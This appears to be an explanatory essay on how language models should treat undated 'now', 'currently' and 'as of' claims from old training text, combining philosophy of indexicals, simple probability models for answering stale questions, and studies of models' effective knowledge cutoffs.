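# How language models should handle "now", "currently" and "as of" in old training text

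## How an undated "now" enters a language model

A language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents written over many years. Much of that text describes the world as it was on the day of writing, such as who currently governs a country, which version of a program is the latest, or what a ticket costs now. These sentences often have no date. The model still learns from them, and months or years later a user may ask a question that one of them seems to answer.

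Words such as "now", "today" and "currently" are temporal indexicals, meaning the time they refer to depends on when someone uses them. A model that repeats an old "now" changes the date the word refers to. It can instead attach the original date to the claim, warn that the claim may be out of date, decline to assert it, or search for newer text.

Suppose a language model learned from a March 2025 news article containing the sentence "Keir Starmer is currently the UK prime minister". The sentence was true at the time, because Starmer held the office from 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham took over, according to the British government's biographies *The Rt Hon Sir Keir Starmer KCB KC MP* and *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*. Burnham is the seventh prime minister in ten years, as Schumacher (2026) noted in *UK*, a Deutsche Welle report on the handover, so sentences like this one often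 go out of date. If a user asks the model in December 2026 who the prime minister is, the right answer is Burnham, but the article names Starmer.

The example involves three dates. The article's "currently" refers to the document date, March 2025. The training cutoff, the date after which the model's training data contains no new text, is 31 December 2025. The question date is the day in December 2026 when the user asks.

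"Starmer" is then a stale answer, one that was once true but is false at the question date. Who is prime minister is also a drifted fact, meaning that the correct answer has changed since the training cutoff. An answer can be stale even if the fact has not drifted. If the same model had named Rishi Sunak, Starmer's predecessor, on New Year's Day 2026, its answer would have been stale even though the prime minister had not changed since the cutoff and the training data contained Starmer's name.

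The document date is the easiest of the three dates to lose. The World Economic Forum's profile page *Keir Starmer* has no date beyond a 2025 copyright notice, and it lists Starmer as both Prime Minister and Leader of the Opposition, the post held by the head of the largest party outside government. Nobody can hold both posts at once, so the titles evidently come from different years, but both appear as current. The introduction to the Museum of the Prime Minister's page *The Prime Ministers of the United Kingdom* describes biographies of "all 58 past and present" holders of the office, but the list below it includes Burnham, the 59th. Somebody seems to have added the biography without updating the count. Even a correct document date for such a page would not date each sentence on it.

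### The same words, a different claim

Philosophers of language worked out why copying such a sentence goes wrong well before there were language models. The philosopher David Kaplan, in *Demonstratives* (1989), distinguished two kinds of meaning. The character of an expression is the rule by which a competent speaker finds what it refers to on a given occasion. For "now" the rule is to take the time of use. The content is what a speaker actually says with the expression on that occasion. Kaplan represented both as functions, which for a whole sentence gives:

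character + context of use → content

content + state of the world → true or false

If someone says "Keir Starmer is now the prime minister" in March 2025, the context supplies that month, so the content is that Starmer is prime minister in March 2025, which is true and will always be true. In December 2026 the same character yields the false claim that Starmer is prime minister in December 2026. The heading "Current role holder" on the government's *Prime Minister* page works the same way. Burnham's name now stands under it, but the heading can stay in place while its content changes with each new occupant.

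Conversely, keeping the content can require changing the words. Kaplan quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that someone who wants to repeat what they said the day before with "today" has to say "yesterday" instead.

When a machine passes on someone else's sentence, it is less obvious whose "now" counts. Kaplan noticed a similar problem with recorded messages. When an answering machine plays "I am not here now", the caller takes "now" to mean the time of playback, not the time of recording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Demonstratives and Indexicals* gives a written example, in which a person who sticks last week's note, "I will return at 2:30", back on the office door makes a new utterance with an old piece of paper. A model's answer is like the note, because the user takes "currently" to mean the date of the question.

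The comparison is limited because the owner of the answering machine records the greeting for later playback, whereas the journalist writing in March 2025 used "now" to mean March 2025. The "now" in the article still refers to that month, but when a model repeats the statement in its own answer, "now" refers to the time of the answer. A model can avoid this shift by quoting the article and giving its date.

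### Five kinds of time expression

The table lists "now", the most visible case, alongside four other ways of placing a claim in time, each as it might appear in a text from March 2025.

| Kind | Example | What it refers to | Effect of repeating it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure indexical | "Starmer is now prime minister" | The document date | False |
| Relative date | "Starmer took office eight months ago" | July 2024, counting back from the document date | False: the count now leads to April 2026 |
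| Explicit date | "As of March 2023, the prime minister was Rishi Sunak" | March 2023 | Still true |
| Hidden indexical | "The latest version is 4.2" | Versions out by the document date | False if a newer version exists |
| Plain present tense | "Starmer leads the government" | The document date, though no word marks it | False |

In Kaplan's account, the rules of the language and the context are enough to determine what a pure indexical refers to, without a pointing gesture or special intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Indexicals* adds "current", "currently" and "presently" to the usual list of indexicals, and news and reference text mostly use these words to mark the present. The length of time such words cover varies. In the entry's example, "Today we ride in automobiles", "today" means an era. A statement containing "currently" may stay true for another thousand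 years in a geology textbook but for only a week in a football report.

Relative dates become wrong faster than anything else in the table. "Two years ago" means 2023 in a text from 2025, but 2024 in an answer from 2026. The phrase becomes wrong as time passes, even if nobody leaves office and no product changes.

Explicit dates, by contrast, keep a sentence's meaning fixed. Kaplan's example, "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077", makes one and the same claim whoever says it and whenever they say it, and he remarks that such sentences are very useful to people who want to leave historical records. But a dated claim covers only its own date, so a reader can't be certain that something true "as of March 2023" is still true in December 2026.

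"The latest version" doesn't contain the word "now", but its meaning depends on a date it doesn't state. "The newest model", "the reigning champion" and "the record" work the same way in practice. The term "hidden indexical" has a stricter meaning in semantics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as an unpronounced element of a sentence that depends on context. Whether "latest" involves such an element is a question for linguists.

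An undated "now" is hardest to detect when only the present tense conveys it. Kaplan describes two ways of understanding "I am writing". Either the verb carries a silent "now" and the sentence makes a claim about one particular moment, or the sentence expresses something neutral about time, which is true at some moments and false at others. On both readings, one needs a date to tell whether it is true. English uses the same tense for facts that hardly ever change, so "Paris lies on the Seine" has the same grammar as "Starmer leads the government". A program that searched for words like "currently" to flag claims that may go out of date would miss a large share of them.

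### How conflicting sentences become competing answers

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Software splits the training documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability. This happens trillions of times. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For any stretch of text, the average error is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows that text in the training data.

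The March 2025 article probably had a date in its web address or in the code of the page. But training generally ignores this information, as Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, an early study of the problem. If the date isn't in the text itself, the model has to predict the next word without it.

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 undated sentences that begin "The UK prime minister is currently" and continue with a name. The numbers are invented, but the years in office come from the government's list *Past Prime Ministers*.

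| Name | In office | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Theresa May | 2016 to 2019 | 170 |
| Boris Johnson | 2019 to 2022 | 350 |
| Liz Truss | 2022 | 30 |
| Rishi Sunak | 2022 to 2024 | 200 |
| Keir Starmer | from 2024 | 250 |

All 1,000 sentences were true on their document dates. Without the dates, they give five different answers to the same question, and the model does best in training by assigning Johnson a probability of 35 per cent, Starmer 25 per cent, and so on down the table. Its most probable continuation is then Johnson, who left office in 2022, although the cutoff is the end of 2025. The word "currently" does not help the model choose between the five names, because it appears before all of them.

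In symbols, with *t* for the document date:

P(name | opening) = Σₜ P(*t* | opening) × P(name | opening, *t*)

If the model had the date, the last factor would put nearly all the probability on one name, except around a handover. Without the date, the model can learn only the weighted average on the left, an effect Dhingra and colleagues call averaging. In their example, the basketball player LeBron James "plays for" the Cavaliers in some documents and the Lakers in others, so a model may end up with low confidence in either team.

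Real training data offers more clues than the invented table, because the surrounding text often indicates the period. A paragraph about the 2016 vote to leave the European Union makes Cameron or May more probable. Models also learn links between years and verb tense, so that "In 1960 there" leads to "was". Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used this regularity in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* to estimate which year a model treats as the present. Recent documents also outnumber old ones, which Dhingra and colleagues attribute to people updating old pages as well as publishing more new ones. This imbalance favours Starmer in the example. Even so, a model's effective cutoff for a subject, the date its knowledge best matches, is often earlier than its training cutoff.

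A perfect record of document dates would let the model pick Starmer over Johnson, but it would not help with Burnham. In text up to the end of 2025, Burnham is the mayor of Greater Manchester, elected in 2017, 2021 and 2024. The model cannot learn of a later handover by reweighting text written before it happened.

After pretraining, fine-tuning, system prompts and retrieval can each change what the model does with its probabilities. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers, so that it responds to a user rather than merely continuing a text. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message, and it can state the date. In retrieval, software searches the web or a database when the question arrives and adds what it finds to the model's input. These pages have their own document dates,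 and some will be like the World Economic Forum's profile.

### What the model can answer

If a user asks in December 2026 who the UK prime minister is, a model that continues its old training text answers "Keir Starmer is currently the prime minister", which is the stale answer.

Re-anchoring restates the claim with its source date, as in "In March 2025, Keir Starmer was the UK prime minister." This applies Frege's change of wording to a political office, and it requires the document's date or a good estimate of it. The government's biography of Starmer gives both the start and end of his term, but a model with a 2025 cutoff can supply only the start.

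A model can express temporal uncertainty by giving the last known answer and saying how likely it is to have changed: "Keir Starmer was prime minister at the end of 2025, and there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that somebody else is by now." To do this, the model needs a rough idea of the question date and of how often the fact changes. It can roughly estimate the rate of change from the list of past prime ministers. There were five changes in the ten years from 2016 to 2025, an average of one every two years. If changes occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the eleven months after the cutoff is 1 − e^(−0.5 × 11/12), or about 37 per cent. Counting from 1998 instead, with seven changes in 28 years, lowers the chance to about 20 per cent.

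Withholding means declining to say whether the claim is true at the question date, as in "I can't say who the prime minister is today, because my training data ends in 2025." To do this, the model must recognize that the question is about something that can change, but it doesn't need to estimate how fast.

A model can look the answer up and use newer text instead of the old text. For example, it finds the government's page and answers, "Andy Burnham, who took office on 20 July 2026." A model can also combine policies, for instance by re-anchoring the claim to its date and adding a warning, as in "Keir Starmer held the office in March 2025, but that may have changed since."

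## Arguments about when an old "now" may be repeated

Before repeating an old "currently", a model has to work out which date the word referred to. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly through the example of messages recorded on telephone answering machines. The model then has to judge whether the claim still holds when the question is asked, which depends on how often such facts change. The best wording for its answer depends on both judgments and on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

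### Which date an old "now" refers to

In Kaplan's logic, a speaker is always present at the place and time of speaking. "I am here now" is therefore true whenever anyone says it, and "I am not here now" is always false. Yet callers who hear "I am not here now" from an answering machine learn something true. Sidelle (1991) named the puzzle in *The Answering Machine Paradox*, and philosophers have since proposed at least four answers.

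*Shifting perspective on indexicals* (Bowker, 2022) discusses a case by the philosopher Stefano Predelli that separates them. At four o'clock Jones writes "I am not here now" and leaves the note for his wife, whom he expects home at six. She is late and reads it at ten. Suppose also that Jones was out from five until nine.

| What fixes "now" | Time it refers to | The note is |
|---|---|---|
| The time of writing or recording | Four o'clock | False |
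| The time of reading or hearing | Ten o'clock | False |
| The time the writer had in mind | Six o'clock | True |
| A convention for notes of this kind | Ten o'clock, if the convention is the time of reading | False |

Those who hold that "now" refers to the time of recording must explain how a false answering-machine message can inform callers. Connolly (2017), in *I'm Here Now, But I Won't Be Here When You Get This Message*, argues that callers join in a game of make-believe in which the machine's owner is speaking at the other end of the line. On this account, callers learn the truth from the game, and the words keep their ordinary meaning.

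Sidelle took a recorded "now" to refer to the time of hearing, arguing that the owner of an answering machine arranges for an utterance to happen later. Briciu defends a version of this view in *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*, arguing that recording devices let people speak at a distance just as other devices let them act at a distance.

Predelli argued that "now" refers to the time the writer had in mind, because the content of Mr Jones's note should not depend on whether his wife is late. The usual objection is that if intention alone determines the reference, a speaker can make "now" refer to any time, and readers cannot know which.

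Readers could rely on a convention to tell which time a "now" refers to. *Shifty Characters* (Michaelson, 2014) argues that the rules for "I", "here" and "now" change when people use recording technology, so that a spoken "now" refers to the time of speaking and a "now" in a note to the time of reading. But two written examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show that the medium alone doesn't determine the time. On a postcard, the "now" in "it's raining here in Venice right now" refers to the time of writing, while in a will, the "now" in "if my lawyer is reading this, I am now dead" refers to the time of reading.

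Radulescu (2025), in *On Detonating*, argues that intention and convention together determine what "now" refers to. A speaker chooses a condition from a short list that the language community already knows, such as "when I write this" or "when somebody reads this", and "now" refers to the time when that condition is met. Radulescu calls this a detonation condition, by analogy with a bomb that can have a short fuse or a trigger. If Jones wanted his "now" to take effect when his wife read the note, and merely expected her to read it at six, it refers to ten o'clock, when she actually read it. If he wanted it to take effect at six regardless of when she read it, Radulescu has no clear intuition, since people have no established practice of using notes that way.

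These disagreements matter less for a newspaper article than for a note on the kitchen table. In the March 2025 article about Starmer, "now" refers to the same date whether it is fixed by the time of writing, the journalist's intention or the conventions of news. Only the time of reading gives a different date, and using it would make the journalist's accurate report false from the day Burnham took office. The document date is therefore the right date for "now" in news.

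Dating "now" to when the words were written is less clearly right for a web page that somebody keeps up to date. Radulescu gives the example of an office-door note, "I'm not in right now", whose "now" refers to the time of each reading for as long as the author leaves it up. The government's heading "Current role holder" works in much the same way. If the owner is maintaining the page, the best date for its claims is the day software copied it for the training data, which may be years after somebody typed the words. If the owner has forgotten about the page, that date is too late. A model that sees only the text usually can't tell whether the page was being maintained.

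In some texts "now" refers to the time being described, rather than the time of writing or reading. Bowker repeats Predelli's example of a passage from 1996, which begins "It is 1796. Napoleon, now commander of the French troops in Italy" and goes on to say that he wins a battle. A system that attached the document date to every "now" would wrongly date Napoleon's command to 1996.

Bowker mainly argues that such examples can't settle which theory is right, because readers adjust. Mrs Jones knows when her husband expected her, so she can read the note as if it were six o'clock even if "now" strictly refers to ten. People who find an old newspaper in a drawer make the same adjustment, but someone who asks a language model a question can't, because they see neither the newspaper nor its date.

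All four theories give the same date for "currently" in the model's own answer, because the user reads the word seconds after the model produces it. The date is in question again only if the user saves the answer or pastes it into a report, because the answer then becomes another undated document.

When a model repeats "now", the word refers to the question date even if the model doesn't know that date. Kaplan imagines a kidnapped heiress, locked in the boot of a car, who doesn't know what time it is or where she is. If she thinks "It is quiet here now", her "here" and "now" still refer to that place and that moment.

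In one of Briciu's cases, a station master records the announcement "The train now approaching does not stop here", and a machine plays it as a train arrives and stops. Briciu and Radulescu disagree about when the station master spoke, but both hold the station master responsible for a false statement. A developer who releases a model likewise sets up a machine that will produce "now" at times the developer can't know in advance.

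Kaplan also reports a suggestion by the philosopher Keith Donnellan. If sound travelled so slowly that people heard each other long after they spoke, a language might need two words for "now", one for the time of speaking and one for the time of hearing. The text a language model is trained on reaches the model's readers years after it was written, but English has only one word for both times.

### Losing track of the date

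Under Frege's rule, someone who wants to express the same belief a day later must replace "today" with "yesterday". The rule works only for someone who knows how much time has passed. Kaplan tested it on Rip Van Winkle, the character in Washington Irving's story who sleeps for twenty years. *Belief Retention* (Bozickovic, 2014) describes the case. Rip thinks "Today is beautiful", falls asleep and wakes up believing he has slept for one day, so he says "Yesterday was beautiful". He has applied the rule correctly, but his "yesterday" refers to a day twenty years after the one he 1remembers.

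Philosophers disagree about whether Rip still has his old belief. Gareth Evans held that Rip has lost it and only thinks he has kept it. Kaplan found this strange, since Rip appears to remember the beautiful day perfectly well. John Perry also disagrees with Evans, and argues in *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters* that it is remarkably easy to retain a belief.

Bozickovic agrees with Kaplan and Perry, and says that to keep a belief about a day, a person must have formed it from that day alone and must go on thinking of the day as the same one. Rip meets both conditions. But Bozickovic adds that Rip's word "yesterday" refers to the day before he woke up, whatever he means by it, so if it rained that day, he has said something false. The same can happen to anyone who doesn't notice that midnight has passed and goes on saying "today".

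So someone can keep the right information and still express it wrongly. A model with accurate records up to the end of 2025 makes Rip's mistake if it assumes no time has passed and calls 2025 "this year" or 2024 "last year". It can avoid this by using calendar dates, which it can do without knowing when the question is asked. That is a strong argument for re-anchoring, provided the model uses a date rather than a phrase such as "last year".

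A model that never had the document date is worse off than Rip. His belief comes from one particular day, whereas the model's tendency to name Starmer or Johnson comes from hundreds of sentences written on different days, so it fails Bozickovic's first condition. Rip can also work out that his beautiful day was twenty years ago once somebody tells him what year it is, but a model told that it is December 2026 still can't work out how old the claim is, because it doesn't have the date the claim was written.

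Schlenker's survey *Indexicals* (2017) describes another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory and is in a well-stocked library at Stanford. He can read any number of facts about Rudolf Lingens without being able to say "I am Rudolf Lingens". His situation is closer to that of a model that does have dates in its training data. Such a model may have learned a complete list of prime ministers up to 2025, with the date each took office, but it could not determine from the list, or from more text in the same training data, how long ago the list ended.

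### How annotators and editors date a "now"

One practical rule for handling old text comes from computational linguistics, where researchers label the events and time expressions in a document so that software can put them in order. Under TimeML and related standards, annotators relate events to the document creation time, which is another term for the document date.

*Brundlefly at SemEval-2016 Task 12* (Fries, 2016) describes two systems built for a contest using clinical and pathology notes from the Mayo Clinic. The software had to label each medical event, such as a diagnosis, as before the note's creation time, overlapping it, both before and overlapping it, or after it. About 42 per cent of the time expressions were simple dates. If a date lacked a year, as in "October 16", Fries's program took the year from the nearest date earlier in the note or, if there was none, used the year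 the note was written. Words such as "currently" and "today's" counted as evidence that a nearby event overlapped the creation time, and "ago" as evidence that it was in the past.

Fries's system scored 0.743 on this task, where 1 is perfect. A simple baseline scored 0.675, and the best system in the contest scored 0.843. The scores are ten years old and are weak evidence about present-day models. But even the best system made many mistakes, although every system received the note's creation time. Re-anchoring requires a model to do the same task, often on documents that have no date.

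Wikipedia's editors write sentences that people will read years later, so the site's style manual advises them to replace words such as "currently" and "recently" with dates in most articles. They can also mark a claim with the phrase "as of". The Koha Community Wiki's *Template:As of*, a page on a library-software project's wiki that draws on Wikipedia's instructions, explains which date to use. A claim that still holds takes the date of the most recent reliable source, while something like a census figure takes the date the source was produced. Editors don't need the template inside quotations, where "now" refers to the quoted person's time.

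The rule about sources applies to language models, which often date a claim by their training cutoff. Suppose the newest text about a small town's mayor in a model's training data is from December 2023, the model's cutoff is December 2025, and a user asks who the mayor is in December 2026. "As of December 2025, the mayor is Smith" makes the information look one year old when it is three years old. The model should write "as of December 2023" under Wikipedia's convention.

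In a 2008 Wikipedia discussion, one editor objected that "as of" could go in front of anything that might ever change, such as "As of 2008, he is the owner of the Dallas Mavericks", about the businessman Mark Cuban. Cuban was certain to stop owning the basketball team at some point, so the label was justified under the guidelines. He sold his majority stake at the end of 2023, so for fifteen years readers saw a warning about a change that hadn't happened. The editor also complained that "as of" is ambiguous, because it can mark either the beginning or the end of a period. Some readers could take "As of March 2025, Starmer was prime minister" to mean that he took office that month, so "In March 2025" is clearer.

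### The chance that an old claim still holds

Neither convention tells a model whether the dated claim is still true. For that it needs an estimate of how often such facts change. The 37 per cent chance that Britain changed its prime minister within eleven months came from a general formula. Suppose a fact changes *r* times a year on average, and is equally likely to change at any moment. Divide a period of *t* years into *n* short intervals. The chance of no change in one interval is about 1 − *rt*/*n*, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

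p = e^(−*rt*)

where *p* is the probability that the claim still holds. The period *t* starts at the last date for which the model has evidence, and ends at the question date.

After a year and a half, the result depends almost entirely on the kind of fact. A country's capital might change once in a thousand years (*r* = 0.001), which gives *p* ≈ 0.999. If chief executives serve four years on average (*r* = 0.25), *p* ≈ 0.69. If a program gets a new version about every twenty months (*r* = 0.6), *p* ≈ 0.41 for the claim that version 4.2 is the latest.

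The formula is wrong for facts that change on a timetable. A US president is very unlikely to leave office in the second year of a term and fairly likely to leave at the end of the fourth, so a constant rate of 0.25 makes the old answer look much too doubtful early in the term. For a ticket price that holds "until 31 March", the model should compare the dates.

Uncertainty about the rate also matters, and it makes the old claim more likely to hold than the average rate suggests. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.1, its average is 0.6. But the chance of surviving a year and a half is then the average of 0.86 and 0.19, which is about 0.53, not 0.41. (Whether real models can estimate these chances is a question for experiment.)

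### What to answer, given that chance

Choosing an answer also requires putting a value on being right or wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that withholding an answer scores 0, and that a flat assertion, such as "The chief executive is Smith", scores +1 if it is right and −4 if it is wrong. A re-anchored answer, such as "In mid-2025 the chief executive was Smith", scores +0.7 if Smith still has the job, because the user learns something useful but may have to check it. It scores −0.5 if Smith has left, because some users will take it to mean that Smith is still in charge, even though the sentence is true.

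The expected scores are then:

- flat assertion: *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4
- re-anchored answer: 0.7*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.2*p* − 0.5
- withholding: 0

Re-anchoring does better than withholding if 1.2*p* − 0.5 > 0, which means *p* > 0.42. It does better than a flat assertion if 1.2*p* − 0.5 > 5*p* − 4, which means *p* < 0.92. Between those values, it is the best of the three.

The model can add the chance of change to the dated claim: "In mid-2025 the chief executive was Smith, and there is about a 30 per cent chance that this has changed." If this warning cuts the loss from −0.5 to −0.2, the expected score becomes 0.9*p* − 0.2, and the range of *p* in which this answer is best widens to about 0.22–0.93. Nearly all the widening is at the lower end, where the old answer is probably out of date.

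| Fact, after 1.5 years | *p* | Flat assertion | Re-anchored | Re-anchored with chance of change | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's capital | 0.999 | +0.99 | +0.70 | +0.70 | 0 |
| A chief executive | 0.69 | −0.56 | +0.32 | +0.42 | 0 |
| A program's latest version | 0.41 | −1.97 | −0.01 | +0.17 | 0 |

For the prime minister in December 2026, with evidence up to the end of 2025, *p* is about 0.63. Answering only "Starmer" has an expected score of −0.84, while a dated answer that states the chance of change has an expected score of about +0.37. With the dated answer, the model would still have been wrong to expect Starmer, but the user would have had a reason to check.

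By these thresholds, a flat assertion about the chief executive is best until the information is about four months old. After that, re-anchoring is best until the information is three and a half years old, or six years old if the model states the chance of change. For the program, a flat assertion is best for only about the first seven weeks.

The upper threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong unqualified statement. If the penalty is 1 point instead of 4, the threshold falls from 0.92 to about 0.63, and a model should state many more facts without a date. If the penalty is 20 points, as it might be for a drug dose that has since been withdrawn, the threshold rises to about 0.98. Different products could therefore reasonably use different policies with the same model and the same estimate of *p*.

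### Objections to each policy

The case for flat assertion is that most questions are about things that hardly ever change. In the example, adding a date to the name of a capital lowers the score by 0.29 points and gives the user no useful information. The case against it is that users can't tell a stale answer from a correct one. "The chief executive is Smith" has the same wording whether *p* is 0.99 or 0.3, so the user doesn't know when to check. A defender of flat assertion can reply that it should therefore be used only when *p* is high. That is a good reply, but it means the model needs some estimate of how likely the fact is to have changed, even to answer plainly.

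Re-anchoring requires the source date, which the model may not have. A wrong date can turn a true claim into a false one. If a model takes a March 2023 article that calls Rishi Sunak the prime minister and writes "In March 2025 the prime minister was Rishi Sunak", it has added an error.

But a model doesn't need the exact date. It can write "in 2023", "in the early 2020s" or, if it has no better clue, "in text from before 2026". A vaguer date is less useful but more likely to be right. The model can also average the survival formula over the possible dates. If the newest evidence about a chief executive is equally likely to be one, two, three or four years old, the average *p* is about 0.56, which is well inside the range for re-anchoring. The model shouldn't choose the most likely month and present it as if the text had stated it.

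Temporal uncertainty has a different weakness. Almost anything can change, as the Wikipedia editor noticed in 2008. If a model adds "this may have changed" to the capital of France as well as to yesterday's exchange rate, readers will learn to skip the warning. If a quarter of readers ignore both the date and the warning and treat the answer as a flat assertion, the average loss when the fact has changed rises from 0.2 to 1.15. The answer then does better than withholding only if *p* is above about 0.60, instead of 0.22.

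The best remedy is to warn less often and more specifically. If a model states stable facts without a warning but says there is "about a one-in-three chance" that the prime minister has changed, readers have a reason to pay attention, because the warning differs from one answer to the next. The number has to be roughly right, though, because a model that says "one in three" about everything is only repeating a standard disclaimer.

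A model that refuses to repeat old answers will withhold many correct ones. If it won't name any chief executive after a year and a half, about 69 per cent of the names it withholds are still right. Even when the question is about a program's latest version, 41 per cent of the withheld answers are still right. The user may also reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model has no information about the company.

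Supporters of withholding can answer that a refusal at least sends people to a newer source, whereas people given an old name may not look further. This argument is strongest for exchange rates, live scores and train times, where the last known value is almost certainly wrong and is of little use. For a chief executive, the model can withhold the claim about the present and still give the information it has, by saying "I can't confirm who runs the company today, but Smith did in mid-2025." On the illustrative scores, complete silence is best only if *p* is below 0.42, or below 0.22 when the model can state the chance of change.

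### If the model can search

A model with access to search has another option. Suppose the wait for a search takes 0.1 points off the score, and the model then gives a flat answer that is right 97 per cent of the time. The expected score is 5 × 0.97 − 4 − 0.1 = 0.75, which is better than any answer from memory unless *p* is above 0.95. So the model should look up the chief executive and the latest version, but it needn't look up the capital of France.

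The result depends on the quality of the search. If the model's flat answer is right only 85 per cent of the time after searching, the expected score drops to 0.15, and the model would do better to give its old answer from memory, with the date and the chance that it has changed, whenever *p* is above about 0.39. If the flat answer is right less than 82 per cent of the time, searching and then giving it is worse than saying nothing.

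The survival formula also applies to pages found by a search. If the page naming the latest version is a week old, *p* is about 0.99 and the model can state the answer without qualification. If the page is two years old, *p* is about 0.30, which is lower than the 0.41 for the model's own memory from eighteen months ago. A model that trusts a page because it found it today confuses the date of the search with the date of the text. If the page has no date, the model can attribute the claim to the source, as in "according to the company's website, which doesn't give a date", or look for another page.

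## The year a model assumes, in its training data and its internals

The survival formula needs the date of the newest evidence and the date of the question, and a model often has neither. Its developer may publish a training cutoff, but much of what the model learned about a subject can be years older. Unless someone tells the model the date of the question, it has to assume one. Experiments on small open models suggest that the grammar they use implies one year, while they give a different year when someone asks them directly.

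### Why a model's knowledge is older than its cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff in *Dated Data*. They imagine someone asking a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realizing that the model learned the 2022 tax code best.

Their method uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is *e* raised to the average error per token, so a model that gave each actual token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity tends to be low for text that the model saw often in training. Cheng and colleagues chose 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages and collected monthly versions of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The month with the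 lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three of the models were trained on the Pile, an open collection of text that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from that month. The training data for RedPajama, a later model, included a copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for copies of the same pages and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. In RedPajama's data, more than 80 per cent of the copies were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a series of snapshots of the web. A snapshot from 2023 still contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016, some of it copied onto other websites. The developers of one Falcon model left out Wikipedia's own site, but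 the model still best matched the Wikipedia of January 2020.

Developers usually try to remove duplicates before training, but their software misses many, including copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Many copies of old versions therefore stay in the data, while the newest official copy may appear only once. Stricter removal doesn't necessarily help. The Pile's developers deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff than those trained on the original.

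Perplexity shows which text a model predicts best, which may differ from the answer it gives to a question. But answers also lag behind the training data. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write roughly 20,000 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers were most accurate when graded against the correct answers for 2019.

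Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested newer models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They looked for dates when a model's accuracy suddenly dropped, and compared those dates with the cutoff its developer stated and the one the model gave.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gave | Drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
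| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with this pattern went through a main stage of training that ended in early 2023, followed by lighter updates. But at least eleven models from nine developers had their first drop in score between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web data these companies share may have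 become thinner. Refusals also lower the scores, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer nearly half the questions about the middle period.

The figures for gpt-oss-120b show how much a wrong date can matter. Suppose a user asks it in September 2025 who runs a company, and chief executives serve four years on average. If the model's evidence ends in September 2023, the chance that the chief executive it names is still in the job is about 61 per cent. If the model wrongly assumes its evidence ends in September 2021, it will put the chance at 37 per cent. On the illustrative scores used earlier, it should give a dated answer in the first case and withhold it in the second, although it has the same information in both.

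### Verb tense as a clock

A model's choice of verb tense suggests a much later current year than its knowledge of Wikipedia does. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the opening "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of possible next words. As the year gets later, the model's prediction changes from "was" to "will". The associative current year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together are more probable than "was" and "were". On average, these five words accounted for more than 90 per cent of the next-word probability.

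In tests of 13 base models, meaning models that have been pretrained but not fine-tuned, the associative current year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. The month with the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia was on average 2.71 years from the cutoff.

| Base model | Training cutoff | Associative current year | Lowest perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
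| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |

Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but put OLMo 2 7B's present in January 2029. Other wordings gave results similar to the original test's, including when the verb came before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

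Calling the 2.71 years an error is a little unfair, since perplexity on Wikipedia estimates how old a model's Wikipedia knowledge is, and that knowledge can be older than the cutoff. The two methods are more useful together. Llama 3.1 8B switches tense at 2022, but the Wikipedia it predicts best is from May 2019. A model like this could easily treat 2022 as the current year while describing the world of 2019 in the present tense.

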